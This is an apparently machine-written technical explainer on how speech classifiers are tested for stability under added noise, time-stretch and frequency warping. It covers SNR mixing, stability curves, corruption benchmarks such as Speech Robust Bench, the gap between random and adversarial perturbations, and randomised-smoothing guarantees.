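# How stable speech classifiers are under noise, time-stretch and frequency warping, and which speech sounds they lose first

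## What is a speech classifier, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

A speech classifier is a program that assigns a short recording of speech to one of a fixed set of classes, such as single speech sounds, syllables, letter names, the ten digits or a few dozen command words. Phones and smart speakers use classifiers to detect wake words and spoken commands, and researchers use them to find out how much of a speech sound survives in a damaged recording. Everyday recordings contain background noise, and the people in them may differ from the speakers in the training data in speed, pitch and resonance. A classifier is stable if small changes of this kind do not change its decisions. Stability can differ considerably between classes, which overall accuracy does not show. For example, noise that barely affects recognition of the vowel in /ta/ may be enough to make the classifier mistake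 the consonant for /p/ or /k/.

### From a spoken /ta/ to a decision

A token is one recording of one speech unit by one talker, such as a recording of someone saying /ta/. To make this sound, the talker presses the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth, blocking the air, then releases it in a small burst. The vocal folds then vibrate and the vowel begins. The waveform, a plot of air pressure against time, shows near silence, a brief burst and then a louder wave that repeats regularly. A computer stores the waveform as a list of measurements, commonly 16,000 per second, which captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. At that rate, a 300-millisecond syllable becomes a list of 4,800 numbers.

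No two recordings of /ta/ contain the same numbers, so most classifiers work from a more compact description. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) sets out the usual steps. The program first cuts the waveform into overlapping 25 ms frames, starting a new one every 10 ms. The sound hardly changes within a frame that short. The 300 ms /ta/ yields 28 full frames. A Fourier transform then computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. The frames laid side by side form a spectrogram, with time along one axis, frequency along the other and darker shading for more energy. The vowel shows up as a few dark horizontal bars, the formants, which are the frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat amplifies.

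Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the next step imitates this with the mel scale:

mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700)

A step of 100 Hz spans about 90 mels at 500 Hz and about 20 mels at 5,000 Hz. The program adds up the energy in overlapping bands spaced along this scale, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of each sum. This gives a set of log-mel values, typically 80 or 128 per frame. With 80, the /ta/ becomes a grid of 28 by 80 numbers. Because of the logarithm, when a talker moves closer to the microphone, every cell rises by roughly the same amount and the pattern stays the same.

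Many systems go a step further and compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the shape of a frame's log spectrum. The lower coefficients capture its broad shape, which comes mostly from the position of the tongue and lips, and the higher ones capture its fine ripple, which comes mostly from the pitch of the voice. Keeping only the first 12 therefore retains what identifies the sound and drops most of the pitch. Adding a measure of energy and the rates at which all these values change over time gives 39 numbers per frame. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025), a review of word detectors for small devices, still lists log-mel values and MFCCs as the most popular inputs, though some networks take the raw samples. These representations differ in how much they change when the sound changes slightly, mainly because they average over different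 widths of time and frequency.

The classifier turns this description into one score per class. In a neural network, the last layer usually scales the scores so that they are positive and sum to 1, and the program outputs the class with the highest score. If the scores are 0.62 for /ta/, 0.21 for /ka/, 0.12 for /pa/ and 0.05 for everything else, the output is /ta/, and the margin, which is the top score minus the runner-up, is 0.41. Another recording of /ta/ might have a margin of only 0.02. Both count as correct in quiet, but a much smaller change in the scores would make the classifier get the second one wrong.

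Older classifiers often reduced a segment of any length to a fixed number of measurements. Halberstadt and Glass, in *Heterogeneous Acoustic Measurements for Phonetic Classification*, used 61: 12 MFCCs averaged over the beginning, middle and end of the segment, 12 rates of change at each of its two boundaries, and the logarithm of its duration. Stretching a segment by 10% adds the same constant to the log duration whatever the sound, and hardly changes the three sets of averages.

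### Voicing, manner and place

Phoneticians describe a consonant by three properties: voicing, manner and place. Voicing is whether the vocal folds vibrate, as they do for /d/ but not for /t/, which uses much the same tongue movement. Manner is how the mouth obstructs the air. A stop such as /t/ blocks the air completely and then releases it, a fricative such as /s/ forces it through a narrow gap with a hiss, and a nasal such as /n/ lets it out through the nose. Place is where the obstruction is. /p/, /t/ and /k/ are all voiceless stops, but they are made at the lips, the ridge behind the teeth and the soft palate respectively.

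| Manner | Lips | Teeth | Ridge behind the teeth | Just behind the ridge | Soft palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (voiceless, voiced) | /p/, /b/ | | /t/, /d/ | | /k/, /g/ |
| Fricative (voiceless, voiced) | /f/, /v/ | /th/ as in "thing", /dh/ as in "though" | /s/, /z/ | /sh/, /zh/ | |
| Nasal (voiced) | /m/ | | /n/ | | /ng/ |

Classification errors tend to follow these properties even without added distortion. In Halberstadt and Glass's baseline classifier, nearly 80% of confusions stayed within the correct manner class, with stops mistaken for other stops and nasals for other nasals. But vowels and semivowels (sounds like /w/ and /y/) also counted as one manner class, which made up 43% of the test tokens. Many of those confusions were therefore probably between vowels, so the 80% figure is weaker evidence about consonants than it seems.

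### The units and the corpora

The smallest unit in these tests is the phone segment, a stretch of recorded speech cut out and labelled as one speech sound. Most phone segments in the literature come from TIMIT, a corpus of 6,300 English sentences, ten from each of 630 speakers. Annotators labelled every sound by hand and corrected the start and end times that a program had proposed. Researchers usually merge the corpus's 61 labels into 39 before scoring. In the version Halberstadt and Glass used, the training set has 140,225 segments, of which 58,840 are vowels or semivowels and only 16,134 are stops.

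A CV syllable is a consonant followed by a vowel, such as /ta/, usually meaningless and spoken by itself. CV syllables are useful in experiments because the experimenter can hold the vowel fixed and vary only the consonant. The English names of the letters "B", "D", "P", "T" and "V" also share a vowel and differ only in their consonant.

The standard collection for digits and command words is Speech Commands, which *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) describes as the most famous open benchmark for keyword spotting. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, reports 105,829 clips of up to one second, covering 35 words and 2,618 speakers. The words include "zero" to "nine" and commands such as "stop" and "left", and Warden added "tree" partly because it resembles "three". Volunteers recorded themselves on their own phones and laptops. Crowd workers typed the word they heard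 in each clip, and Warden removed the clips where the answer did not match. Only one worker checked each clip, so some mislabelled or barely audible clips may remain. The recordings also contain background noise from the room, so "quiet" in a test on this corpus means only that no noise was added. TIDIGITS, an older corpus of 25,000 digit sequences from 300 speakers, was recorded in a quiet room.

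The number of clips per word is also uneven. Every digit has between 3,727 and 4,052 clips, while "tree" has 1,759 and "forward" has 1,557. A classifier therefore has fewer examples of the rarer words to learn from, and estimates of how often it gets them wrong are less precise.

### Why short, isolated units

A recogniser can use the rest of a sentence to fill in a lost sound. If noise removes the /t/ in "a cup of tea", the words before it still make "tea" likely, so the transcript can still be correct. Testing isolated units removes this context, so a changed decision reflects a change in the sound or in the classifier's handling of it. Fixing the segment boundaries also prevents the classifier from inserting or skipping sounds, so every token gets exactly one answer.

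The listening tests that Halberstadt and Glass compared with their classifier show how much even a little context helps listeners. In a study by Cole and Muthusamy, listeners identified 54.8% of vowels cut out of TIMIT sentences and 65.9% when they also heard one neighbouring segment. The classifier scored 69.8% on the same sixteen vowels, though on different tokens. On stops, listeners did better than the classifier. Lamel played listeners sequences of only three or four sounds, some of them running across word boundaries, so that they couldn't rely on vocabulary or grammar. They misidentified 3.4% of stops between two vowels, while the classifier misidentified 11.3% of the same tokens. The sound evidently contained information about the stops that the classifier failed to extract.

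Even when sounds or words are isolated, a classifier has some help in guessing. Halberstadt and Glass's classifier used how common each sound was in the training data, which favours frequent labels when the acoustic evidence is weak. Whole words also contain some redundancy. A program can recognise "six" from its vowel or from either /s/, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the sounds survived. CV syllables are better for testing which sounds survive, but command words are closer to real use, and according to Garai and Samui, results on isolated one-second clips correlate highly with results on continuous audio.

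### A formula for distortion

Evangelopoulos, Voinea and colleagues (2014), in *Learning An Invariant Speech Representation*, write a large family of distortions in one line. If s(t) is the original recording, the distorted one is

s'(t) = v(t) * s(φ(t)) + n(t)

Here n(t) is the noise, which is added to the speech. Experimenters state its level as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise, expressed in decibels. The function φ(t) deforms time. The term v(t) is a filter, and the asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each value of the signal with a weighted sum of nearby values. Microphones, echoing rooms and telephone lines all act as filters. A traditional telephone line passes only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, which removes much of the hiss of an /s/.

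In the simplest case, the time term is φ(t) = at − τ, where τ shifts the sound in time and a rescales it. Substituting this into the waveform with a = 1.1 shortens the 300 ms /ta/ to 273 ms, but it also raises every frequency by 10%, because the same vibrations now take less time, as when a tape is played too fast. A strict time-stretch changes duration but not pitch or resonances, while a frequency warp changes pitch and resonances but not duration. Substituting φ(t) into the waveform produces neither, and both are easier to write on the spectrogram S(t, f). A time-stretch replaces it with S(φ(t), f), and a frequency warp replaces it with S(t, ψ(f)), where ψ shifts or rescales the frequency axis. Evangelopoulos and colleagues let the mapping act on time, frequency or both.

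### Stable, accurate, robust

Accuracy in quiet is the share of undistorted tokens that the classifier gets right. Stability is the share of tokens whose predicted class stays the same under distortion, whether or not the prediction is correct. The flip rate is the share whose predicted class changes. Robustness requires the prediction to stay correct. Accuracy in quiet, stability and robustness can easily differ, as in an invented example where two classifiers label ten tokens, five of /ta/ and five of /ka/, first in quiet and then in noise.

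| Tokens | True class | A in quiet | A in noise | B in quiet | B in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | /ta/ | /ta/ | /ta/ | /ta/ | /ta/ |
| 4–5 | /ta/ | /ta/ | /ta/ | /ta/ | /ka/ |
| 6–9 | /ka/ | /ta/ | /ta/ | /ka/ | /ka/ |
| 10 | /ka/ | /ka/ | /ka/ | /ta/ | /ka/ |

Classifier A gives the same answers in quiet and in noise, so it is perfectly stable, but it gets four of the ten tokens wrong in both conditions. Its strong bias towards /ta/ also makes /ta/ seem immune to noise. Classifier B changes its answer on three tokens but is more accurate, with nine right in quiet and eight in noise. It gets seven tokens right in both conditions, compared with six for A.

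Three of B's decisions changed, but its accuracy fell by only one token because token 10 flipped from wrong to right and cancelled one of the losses. The change in accuracy cannot exceed the flip rate, but it can be much smaller, partly because a flip from one wrong class to another does not affect accuracy. Measuring only accuracy can therefore underestimate how much the distortion disturbs the classifier. If we compared the classifiers only by their flips, A would rank first.

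Evangelopoulos and colleagues use "stable" in a related but different sense, for the representation that the classifier receives. They call a representation Φ stable if

d(Φ(s), Φ(s')) ≤ L ‖s − s'‖, with L ≤ 1

Stability here means that the description of a sound never changes more than the sound itself. A representation that maps every recording to zero meets this condition but is useless, so the representation must also be discriminative, which means that it gives different descriptions to sounds of different classes. Invariance is defined so that the representation should ignore only transformations that preserve the class.

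That limit matters because some distortions change what was said. The two lowest formants largely determine which vowel a listener hears. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the lowest formant is near 470 Hz for the vowel in "lily" and near 800 Hz for the vowel in "cat". Formants also vary from speaker to speaker, so rescaling the frequency axis by a few per cent mostly sounds like a different person saying the same vowel. A large rescaling can move the formants into the region of another vowel, in which case the new label is correct. Noise can also change what was said. The release of a stop is a short burst of noise, so adding a burst in the right place before a plain "ah" may produce something close to /ta/. When noise completely masks the consonant, a classifier that still outputs /ta/ does so because of its bias, so the unchanged decision isn't evidence of stability.

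## How do you measure sensitivity to added noise?

To measure how sensitive a classifier is to noise, an experimenter adds noise to every test token at several levels and compares the classifier's decisions with those it made in quiet. Two laboratories using the same classifier and recordings can still get results several decibels apart, usually because they calculate the noise level differently or add different kinds of noise.

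### Mixing speech and noise at a chosen level

The noisy recording is

y = x + g·n

where x is the speech, n is a noise recording of the same length and g is the gain that sets the noise level. The power of a recording is the mean of its squared samples, and its root-mean-square (rms) amplitude is the square root of the power. Multiplying the noise by g multiplies its power by g². If Px and Pn are the powers of the speech and the unscaled noise, then

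SNR = 10 log10(Px / (g²·Pn))

and the gain that produces a chosen SNR is

g = sqrt(Px / (Pn · 10^(SNR/10)))

If the speech has an rms amplitude of 0.1 and the noise 0.05, their powers are 0.01 and 0.0025. Multiplying the noise by g = 2 makes it as strong as the speech, which gives an SNR of 0 dB. For 10 dB, g is 0.63, and for 20 dB it is 0.2. Each 6 dB increase in SNR roughly halves the amplitude of the noise. Below 0 dB, the noise is stronger than the speech. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) uses the same definition and warns that SNR does not measure how much of the noise a listener would notice.

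Some experimenters state the amplitude of the noise relative to the speech instead. *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (Tran, Kashyap and Pathirana, 2026) scaled white noise to between 0.01 and 0.25 times the standard deviation of each recording, which equals its rms amplitude if the waveform is centred on zero. When the noise amplitude is r times the speech amplitude, the SNR is −20 log10(r), so this range corresponds to SNRs from 40 dB down to 12 dB. Mistaking r for a ratio of powers halves the result, giving 10 dB instead of 20 dB when r is 0.1. An absolute noise amplitude does not determine the SNR, which also depends on the speech level. Noise with an amplitude of 0.01 gives an SNR of 20 dB when the speech has an rms of 0.1, but about 10 dB when the speech has an rms of 0.03.

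Adding the same stretch of noise to a token at every level helps ensure that differences along the curve come from the level, not the noise sample. Repeating the test with other stretches shows how much the result depends on the sample. Loud mixtures can exceed the range from −1 to 1 in which audio software usually stores samples. Tran and colleagues cut off whatever exceeds this range, which can distort the speech along with the noise. Scaling down the whole mixture avoids this distortion and leaves the SNR unchanged, but if the classifier responds to loudness, the version without added noise must be scaled down too.

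### Short words and weak consonants

The formula doesn't specify which stretch of the recording to average over when calculating Px. The choice matters little for continuous speech, but it can shift the results for short units by several decibels. Suppose a one-second clip is silent except for a 0.4-second word, and the program averages the speech power over the whole clip. Px is then only 0.4 times the power during the word, so the program adds too little noise, and the SNR during the word is 4 dB higher than stated (10 log10(1/0.4)).

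This error shrinks as the word gets longer, from 7 dB for a 0.2-second word to 1 dB for a 0.8-second word. In a test of command words, short words would therefore get less noise than long ones at the same stated SNR, and would seem more robust than they are. Averaging only over the stretch that contains speech removes the problem.

Noise already in the recording also affects the measurement, and many clips in Speech Commands contain it. If a clip has an SNR of 20 dB before the test, adding noise at 30 dB lowers its actual SNR only to 19.6 dB. The curve therefore starts out flat even if the classifier is quite sensitive to noise.

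Within a syllable, the consonant is often much weaker than the vowel. Suppose a 300 ms /ta/ has a 20 ms burst at an rms of 0.02, a 200 ms vowel at 0.1 and silence for the rest (these values are invented). If steady noise is added at an SNR of 10 dB, averaged over the whole syllable, the SNR is about 12 dB in the vowel but about −2 dB in the burst, so the consonant is weaker than the noise even though the stated SNR is 10 dB.

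Cutting out each segment and setting its SNR separately is a fair way to test how well the classifier recognises the shape of each sound at equal relative strength. If an /f/ segment has an rms of 0.01 and a vowel segment 0.1, then at 0 dB each, the vowel gets noise with ten times the amplitude. But in a room the noise doesn't get quieter for an /f/, so this test makes weak sounds look more robust than they would be there.

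### White, speech-shaped and babble noise

White noise has equal power at every frequency. In a recording that extends to 8,000 Hz, half of the noise power lies above 4,000 Hz, where most vowels have little energy. At an overall SNR of 10 dB, the lower formants of a vowel are therefore well above the noise, while weak high-frequency detail such as the burst of a /t/ may be below it. White noise is easy to generate, reproduce exactly and analyze mathematically, but few everyday sounds resemble it.

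Speech-shaped noise is random noise filtered to match the long-term average spectrum of speech. The SNR is therefore roughly the same at low and high frequencies when averaged over many sounds, though not for each sound. Babble, a mixture of several talkers, has a similar average spectrum, but its level rises and falls, and it contains its own bursts and formants. With few talkers, a consonant may fall in a gap in the babble or coincide with another talker's consonant. Results with babble therefore vary more from one stretch of noise to the next, so a test needs more repetitions.

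Experimenters compare noise types at the same SNR. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) compares white noise, babble, a competing talker and perturbations computed to cause errors, at target levels from 0 to 40 dB. But equal SNR doesn't mean equal difficulty. In *Speech Robust Bench*, a benchmark for systems that transcribe whole sentences, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) used two programs that predict listeners' ratings to estimate how much each distortion lowers sound quality. At 10 dB, white noise scored 90.5, music 65.8 and a competing talker 52.3, where higher means worse. White noise at 30 dB scored 52.4, about the same as a competing talker at 10 dB. These scores only estimate sound quality, and a second voice may confuse a recogniser more than it bothers a listener.

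The type of noise made less difference in a test on command words. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, added noise to the Speech Commands test set at 5 dB. Among their networks trained on clean speech, the lowest error rate was 2.7% without added noise, 12.5% with noise from MUSAN (a public collection of music, speech and noise), and 13.2% and 15.0% with two sets of vehicle noises, explosions and gunshots. They tested at only one level, so their figures don't show whether the errors begin at 20 dB or 8 dB. They also warn that testing a classifier on the noises it trained on overestimates its robustness.

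### Curves, thresholds and margins

The stability curve gives the fullest summary. It plots accuracy, or the share of decisions that the noise leaves unchanged, against SNR. Here are two invented classifiers of the ten digits, where chance accuracy is 10%.

| SNR | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 15 dB | 20 dB | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of C | 17% | 33% | 60% | 82% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
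| Accuracy of D | 30% | 43% | 54% | 66% | 75% | 82% | 90% |

An overall curve like this can hide a class that fails at much lower noise levels than the rest, so experimenters also plot a separate curve for each class.

SNR50 is the SNR at which accuracy is halfway between chance and its value in quiet. For C, halfway is 53%, and linear interpolation between the neighbouring points gives an SNR50 of 3.7 dB. For D, halfway is 50% and SNR50 is 3.2 dB. By this measure D is only slightly more robust than C, but at 15 dB, a more common level in everyday use, D makes three times as many errors. SNR50 also depends on each classifier's accuracy in quiet, so the halfway accuracy is lower for a classifier that is poor to begin with.

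The slope at SNR50 captures part of what SNR50 misses. C loses about 5 percentage points of accuracy per decibel there and D about 2. A common way to estimate both numbers from all the points at once is to fit an S-shaped curve,

A(s) = c + (q − c) / (1 + exp(−k(s − SNR50)))

where s is the SNR, c is chance, q is accuracy in quiet and k sets the steepness. The slope at the midpoint is k(q − c)/4. This works badly if the real curve isn't S-shaped, for example if it levels off because the classifier loses one set of sounds at 15 dB and the rest only at 0 dB.

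The area under the curve, divided by the width of the range tested, is the average accuracy over that range. C averages higher than D from −5 to 20 dB (65% against 59%) but lower from −5 to 5 dB (36% against 43%), so an area means little unless the experimenter gives the range and a reason for choosing it.

The flip rate requires no correct labels, so experimenters can measure it on untranscribed recordings. But it counts harmful and helpful flips alike, and a strong bias towards one class can make that class seem immune to noise, as the invented classifiers in the previous section showed.

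Accuracy and flip rate change only when a decision changes, but the margin can shrink well before that. If noise lowers the score for the earlier /ta/ from 0.62 to 0.45 and raises the runner-up's from 0.21 to 0.35, the output is still /ta/, but the margin has dropped from 0.41 to 0.10. Average loss of margin can therefore be used to detect sensitivity at mild noise levels and with fewer tokens. It is hard to compare between classifiers because the scale of the scores is partly arbitrary. In a network with two classes, a difference of 1 between the raw scores gives final scores of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling all raw scores changes these to 0.88 and 0.12 without changing any decision. Final scores near 1 can also hide a large change in the raw scores, so it is better to use the raw scores and divide the loss by the typical margin in quiet.

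### Error relative to a baseline

Benchmarks with many kinds of distortion often divide a classifier's errors by those of a baseline, so that one very hard distortion doesn't dominate the average. Tran and colleagues use four such measures, which they took from image recognition. Corruption error (CE) is the classifier's error rate summed over all levels of one distortion, divided by the same sum for the baseline:

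CE = Σ E(s) / Σ E_base(s)

Relative corruption error (RCE) replaces each error rate with the loss of accuracy since quiet:

RCE = Σ (A_quiet − A(s)) / Σ (A_base,quiet − A_base(s))

The other two are the averages of CE and RCE over all distortions. A value below 1 means the classifier does better than the baseline.

CE and RCE can rank models differently. Tran and colleagues compared an ordinary small neural network, the baseline, with three versions whose first layer was a simulated quantum circuit. One task was to tell disordered voices from healthy ones using a sustained "ah". Under white noise, the three versions had CEs of 0.96 to 0.98, slightly better than the baseline, but RCEs of 1.68 to 1.86, much worse. The baseline was less accurate in quiet but about as accurate in the strongest noise, so it lost less accuracy. The RCEs also varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.44 to 2.64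 over ten runs. RCE is unstable when the baseline loses little accuracy, because it divides by that loss, which is then close to zero.

Baranger and Maison's robustness score has the same weakness. For each network, they measure the gap between its accuracy on the original test set and on a harder one. They divide the gap before a change in training by the gap after it, subtract 1, and average the results across networks. On recordings from another corpus, one change in training scored 30.41, although the networks' accuracies on the two test sets fell by a total of 6 percentage points. Most of that score probably comes from a few networks whose gap was close to zero after the change.

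### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) is a corruption benchmark for speech. The published version covers 114 scenarios, including noise, echoes, filtering, changes of speed and pitch, accents, recordings of meetings and dinner parties, and deliberate attacks. The systems under test transcribe sentences, so the basic measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The loss under a distortion is the word error rate with the distortion minus the rate without it.

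The 2024 version lists levels of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB for white noise, environmental noise, music and a competing talker, and 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB for the attacks. However, the main text of both versions gives 10 to 40 dB for environmental noise, so anyone repeating the test has to check the code. Steps of 10 dB are also too coarse to locate the SNR50 of a small classifier. For example, the invented classifier C falls from 82% to 33% between two neighbouring levels.

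Before averaging over scenarios, Shah and colleagues divide each loss by the distortion's quality score, which is higher for worse recordings, so that failing on a mildly degraded recording counts more than failing on a badly degraded one. The same rise in word errors at 10 dB therefore counts 1.7 times as much with a competing talker, which scored 52.3, as with white noise, which scored 90.5. The factor of 1.7 is partly arbitrary, because they rescaled the quality scores to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and a mean of 100 would have reduced it to 1.4. The choice of mean doesn't change how systems rank within a single scenario, since all their losses are divided by the same number, but it might change how they rank on the overall average.

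Speech Robust Bench's code is public and can apply the distortions to any speech recording, including isolated words. The data is on Hugging Face as *speech_robust_bench_public*, which lists nine subsets. The largest are distorted audiobook recordings in English, French, German and Spanish, and the English one has about 280,000 entries. The dataset omits the attacks, because each system needs its own, and the distorted TED talks, because their licence forbids altered copies. The published results cover only English and Spanish. Hugging Face and Treble Technologies, an acoustic simulation company, have since launched another public leaderboard, for speech picked up at a distance. According to Speech Technology's *Treble Technologies and Hugging Face Benchmark ASR Models*, developers can submit systems to be tested with reverberation, background noise and competing speech. Like Speech Robust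 Bench, this leaderboard ranks speech recognition systems rather than classifiers of single sounds.

### Random noise and the worst case

Ordinary noise has no connection with the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can instead compute the perturbation that changes its decision with the least possible energy. A linear rule for two classes shows how different the two are. The rule multiplies each of the d samples of a recording x by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

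f(x) = w·x + b

It outputs /ta/ if f(x) is positive and /ka/ if it is negative. Let m be the value of f for a particular /ta/, so that m is its margin. Now add white noise whose samples are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The noise changes the sum by a random amount that is itself normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The decision flips if this amount is below −m, which has the probability

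P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which changes the sum by w·δ. For a given length of δ, the sum falls most when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to w, and it then falls by ‖w‖ times that length. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the classes therefore has the length

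‖δ‖ = m / ‖w‖

At the noise level where 16% of random noise recordings flip the decision, σ equals m/‖w‖, the length of the attacker's perturbation, because Φ(−1) is 0.16. But σ is the size of the noise in each audio sample, and the noise vector for the whole recording has length about σ√d. The random noise is therefore about √d times longer than the attacker's perturbation. This factor is 126 (42 dB) for a one-second recording with 16,000 samples and 40 (32 dB) for a 0.1-second segment with 1,600 samples. If white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB flips the decision on a one-second word 16% of the time, a perturbation at 52 dB can reliably flip it.

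Random noise is inefficient because nearly all of it is at right angles to w and doesn't affect the sum. The gap between random and worst-case noise also depends on the flip rate chosen for the comparison. At 1%, the gap is √d divided by 2.33, or about 35 dB for the one-second recording. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a comparable result for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, where random noise must have at least 15 times the norm of the worst-case perturbation.

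Deep networks aren't linear, but their class boundaries may be almost flat near a given input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of √d still holds, up to a constant, if the boundary curves little enough. The condition is strict. For random noise on 16,000 samples, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least 80,000 times the token's distance from it. They also proved that an attacker who can use only some of the d directions, chosen at random, needs a longer perturbation, by a factor of about the square root of d divided by the number of directions available. With 1% of the directions, the perturbation has to be only about ten times longer than the unrestricted one. In tests on four image classifiers, the measured lengths agreed with this prediction to within 10% on average when the attacker could use between 1% and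 100% of the directions. They ran no such test on audio.

Two other papers support the comparison by relating the error rate to the distance to the nearest error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) calculates that for a linear model with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away, and finds that image classifiers roughly follow the same relationship. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the nearest error as far away on average as possible. If that carries over to speech, a curved boundary with the same error rate would bring the nearest error closer.

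Direct evidence from speech recognition shows a large gap between the effects of computed perturbations and random noise, but not its exact size. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) describes a single perturbation computed to disrupt many recordings. With its sample values limited to 100, it succeeded on 65% of recordings, far more often than random noise with the same limit.

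The results of Speech Robust Bench suggest that the linear model is too simple for speech recognisers, and show that a system can do well in white noise but badly under attack. In the linear model, the ratio m/‖w‖ determines both the flip rate in white noise and the length of the smallest attack, so both measures should rank classifiers similarly for inputs of equal length. Shah and colleagues found the reverse for two well-known systems. In white noise, Whisper large had a normalised loss of 2.9 and wav2vec 2.0 large one of 26.0. Under attacks computed for each recording, Whisper lost 53.6 percentage points and wav2vec only 31.1. Part of this reversal may come from the attack, which searches step by step for a damaging perturbation and may search less effectively on some systems than on others.

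One likely reason the linear model fails is the logarithm in log-mel values. In the linear model, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, but in a log-mel spectrogram, noise raises the values of quiet cells. If the noise in a cell has 100 times the power of the speech, the cell's value rises by about 4.6 on a natural logarithmic scale, with only modest variation between noise samples. The classifier may then make the same mistake nearly every time. Experimenters can check this by adding many noise samples to one token. If the wrong answers agree, the cause is a systematic shift rather than chance crossings of a nearby boundary.

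### Guaranteed limits by randomised smoothing

An attack that fails doesn't prove that no perturbation would succeed. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof, though for a modified classifier. The modified version adds white noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier f on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent answer. If the true share of that answer is at least pA, and pA is above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

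R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA)

can change the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For the linear rule, pA is Φ(m/(σ‖w‖)), so R is exactly m/‖w‖, the distance to the boundary. For other classifiers the true limit may be higher. The guarantee concerns the overall length of the perturbation. As *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) notes, it does not extend to other measures of size, such as the largest change in any one sample, although the method also worked well against attacks limited in that way.

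*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a 12-class version of Speech Commands with 5,074 test clips. It expressed each radius as the SNR of a perturbation of that size.

| σ | Clips correct with a guarantee | Median radius | Median radius as SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 0.0160 | 78 dB |
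| 0.01 | 92.65% | 0.0320 | 72 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 66 dB |

The median radius is 3.198σ in every row, which is the maximum the procedure can give. Park and colleagues estimated pA from 10,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% risk of error, so even when all copies agree, they can only conclude that pA is at least 0.9993. The improvement from 84 to 66 dB therefore comes from their choice of σ, and the classifier may tolerate much more noise than these results show. Using ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius only to about 3.8σ.

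Even the best of these guarantees covers only very faint perturbations. A noise vector at 20 dB is about 200 times as long as the radius in the last row. Guaranteeing a decision against every perturbation at 20 dB, with the same number of copies and a one-second clip, would require smoothing noise at about −12 dB and the same answer from the classifier on essentially every copy. The factor of √d is again the cause, because the method uses random noise to rule out the worst case. A stability curve is therefore a much better guide to performance in a noisy room, while smoothing is useful against faint, deliberate attacks.

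Guarantees for audio also depend on where the program adds the noise. Park and colleagues got 91.59% when they added it to the log-mel values at σ = 0.02, compared with 92.10% for the waveform. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first covers changes to the log-mel values and doesn't translate into a limit on changes to the sound. Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the result from 92.25% to 80.05% at σ = 0.0025. Judging from their figures, they had scaled the recordings to an rms of 1, so clipping cut off the peaks of the speech itself and altered the waveform about 270 times as much as the noise did.

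## How do you measure sensitivity to time-stretch and frequency warping?

An experimenter measures a classifier's sensitivity to time-stretch or frequency warping by applying the change to every test token in several fixed amounts and plotting accuracy or flip rate against the amount, as with noise. This test needs more controls than a noise test because the software that stretches a recording also damages it slightly, a stretched word may no longer fit the classifier's input window, and a large enough change can alter what was said.

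The common operations change different properties of a sound. Here is what each does to a hypothetical 300 ms /ta/ with a pitch of 120 Hz and a lowest formant of 700 Hz.

| Operation | Duration | Pitch | Lowest formant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 ms | 120 Hz | 700 Hz |
| Speed change, 10% faster | 273 ms | 132 Hz | 770 Hz |
| Time-stretch, 10% longer | 330 ms | 120 Hz | 700 Hz |
| Pitch shift, 10% up | 300 ms | 132 Hz | 770 Hz |
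| Formant shift, 10% up | 300 ms | 120 Hz | 770 Hz |

### Speed change and time-stretch

To speed up a recording by 10%, a program reads the waveform at intervals of 1.1 samples, interpolating between the stored values, and plays the result at the original rate. The 4,800 samples of the /ta/ become 4,364. Every frequency rises by 10%, so the pitch, the formants and the hiss of a fricative all move up by 12 log2(1.1) = 1.65 semitones, where twelve semitones double the frequency. On the mel scale, the shift grows with frequency, from 46 mels at 500 Hz to 88 mels at 3,000 Hz. With 80 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, a low formant moves by 1.3 bands and a high one by 2.5.

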